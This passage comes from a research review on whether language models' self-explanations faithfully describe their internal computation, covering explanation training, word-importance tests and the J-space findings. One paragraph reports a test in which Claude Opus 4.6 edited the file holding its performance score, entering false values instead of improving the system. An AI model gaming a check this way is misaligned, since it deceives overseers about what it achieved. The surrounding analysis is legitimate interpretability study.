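In a third experiment, models learned to describe what activates a given feature. This ability partly carried over to patterns of internal activity unlike those in the training examples. Predictions of when a pattern would be active, based on these descriptions, had a correlation of 0.50 with its real activity, compared with 0.43 for an untrained model given five attempts. But Li and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each kind of question, so their results don't show that learning to answer one kind helps with another. They warn that people must still check such reports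 by more rigorous methods in high-stakes settings.

### Naming the word that mattered

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used a simpler ground truth. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and recorded which word's removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. For "I hate waking up early", which a model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate". They then trained models to explain their answers in one of three styles: naming the word, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the answer would flip. They counted an explanation as faithful if the edit it implied changed the model's answer.

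When the task was to classify the sentiment of social media posts, training raised the larger model's share of faithful explanations from 14% to 26% for naming the word, from 11% to 20% for blanking it out and from 30% to 60% for replacing it. The highest possible share for the first two was low, because even the most influential word, found by trying every one, changed the answer in only about 30% of the training examples. In the rest, no single word decided the answer, so a one-word explanation was bound to fail.

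After the training, the larger model got slightly worse at blanking out and replacing words on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Only the improvement in naming the word carried over consistently to new tasks, with gains of 7 and 4 percentage points after training on sentiment. Models trained in one style often improved in the others too, which suggests that they had learned more than a format.

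### What a model can put into words

Training may work better for some parts of a computation than for others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal activity that a model can report. For each word in a Claude model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to output that word now or later, on average over a thousand texts. They call the set of these patterns the J-space.

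The J-space makes up a small part of the model's activity but has a large influence on what it reports. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and name it, the pattern for soccer was active just before it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's representation of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7%, and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

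The model also uses these patterns in its reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it activates the pattern for "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

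Other processing bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the passage's language, the model answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A model's report and its behaviour can therefore depend on different representations of the same fact. The swap was artificial, but it shows how an explanation that sounds sincere could fail to describe what the model does.

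This may help explain the addition example. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order. The model may therefore be able to report the result of each step even if it can't report the procedure within the step, such as combining an estimate with a last digit. In a commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache link the addition example to cases in which people invent reasons for their own actions, but they add that the link is not yet sufficiently documented. Swaps also worked poorly for number words, so arithmetic is one of the less certain applications of the theory.

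The findings don't show that a model will report a concept whenever it can. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as the model typed the false values. The method detects only concepts that correspond to a single unit of the model's vocabulary, so it could miss a concept such as "forgot to carry the one". Anthropic notes that the experiments don't show that Claude has experiences.

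Gurnee and colleagues also tried to influence behaviour through explanations. They trained a model on what it should say if someone interrupted its tasks and asked it to reflect, but not on the tasks themselves. The model then behaved dishonestly less often in those tasks. Developers might similarly train a tutor to state good reasons for its hints, hoping it would start choosing hints for those reasons, but they would still have to check that it did.

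### From the mechanism to a usable sentence

Even if researchers knew everything about a computation, they would have to summarize it for users. Qwen3-8B, a small model, has about 8 billion adjustable numbers and uses most of them to produce each word or piece of a word. Reading them all aloud at one per second would take about 250 years.

Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams are much shorter, but every simplification can introduce an error. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and it doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. The researchers then remove the weaker connections, label features by looking at texts that activate them, group similar features by hand, and put the result into words. As a hypothetical example, if each of these five steps kept the account accurate 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, the final description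 would be accurate only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues call their simplifications subjective, and they report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A short explanation can sometimes be accurate. A teacher could use "It estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately," which is accurate because two paths accounted for most of the computation the researchers could see. When many weak influences combine, as they often did in the medical cases, a sentence that names only one of them may be true but misleading.

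What an explanation should leave out also depends on what the reader wants to do, as Leake argued about explanations in general. The student who wrote 85 needs to know which of her answers the tutor relied on, but not how it compared them. A developer who has to correct the tutor's diagnoses doesn't need to know which answers it relied on, but does need to know how it compared them.

Li and colleagues suggest that models could explain themselves in ordinary conversation, so users wouldn't have to read specialists' diagrams. But the models learn from the results of the same technical methods used to make those diagrams, so they can learn the methods' errors too. Even a correct report that replacing some internal activity would change "France" to "Italy" needs further explanation before a student can use it.

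### Testing truth and usefulness together

The training experiments measure whether reports are true, and Doi and colleagues explicitly leave the effect on people to future work. Most experiments with assistants and tutors measure what people do with an explanation without checking it against the system. Hong and Roth's experiment partly connects these two kinds of research, since people used a model's explanations to predict its behaviour. But correct predictions don't show that an explanation matches the mechanism, or that it helps people make their own decisions.

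A combined test would assess whether the same explanation is usable and whether it matches the system's reasoning. Researchers could give an assistant planted preferences like Plunkett and colleagues', so that they know why it recommends each flat. They would then write two equally long and clear explanations of each recommendation. One would name the attributes that decided it, and the other would name attributes that sounded just as reasonable but had little weight. The researchers would randomly give each participant one of the two explanations or none, and some of the recommendations would be bad for the buyer the participants had in mind. They would then compare how often each group accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

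To test a tutor's explanations, researchers would need hints whose causes they had traced, including some based on a wrong diagnosis of the student's mistake. One group of students would read the true reason for each hint, and another would read a plausible false one. The researchers would measure how often students corrected a wrong diagnosis, for example by replying that they had misread 59 as 49, and how well they scored on an unassisted test. A third group could read the true reason in full technical detail, which would show how much its usefulness depends on translating it into plain language.

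If faithful explanations helped users no more than unfaithful ones, faithfulness would matter little for that task, although developers and auditors would still need it. If faithful explanations helped more only when the advice was wrong, users would need them mainly as a safeguard against bad advice. Choosing fair examples would be the hardest part of the test. Researchers can trace only some computations, probably the simpler ones, so the test could make faithful explanations look easier to write and understand than they usually are.
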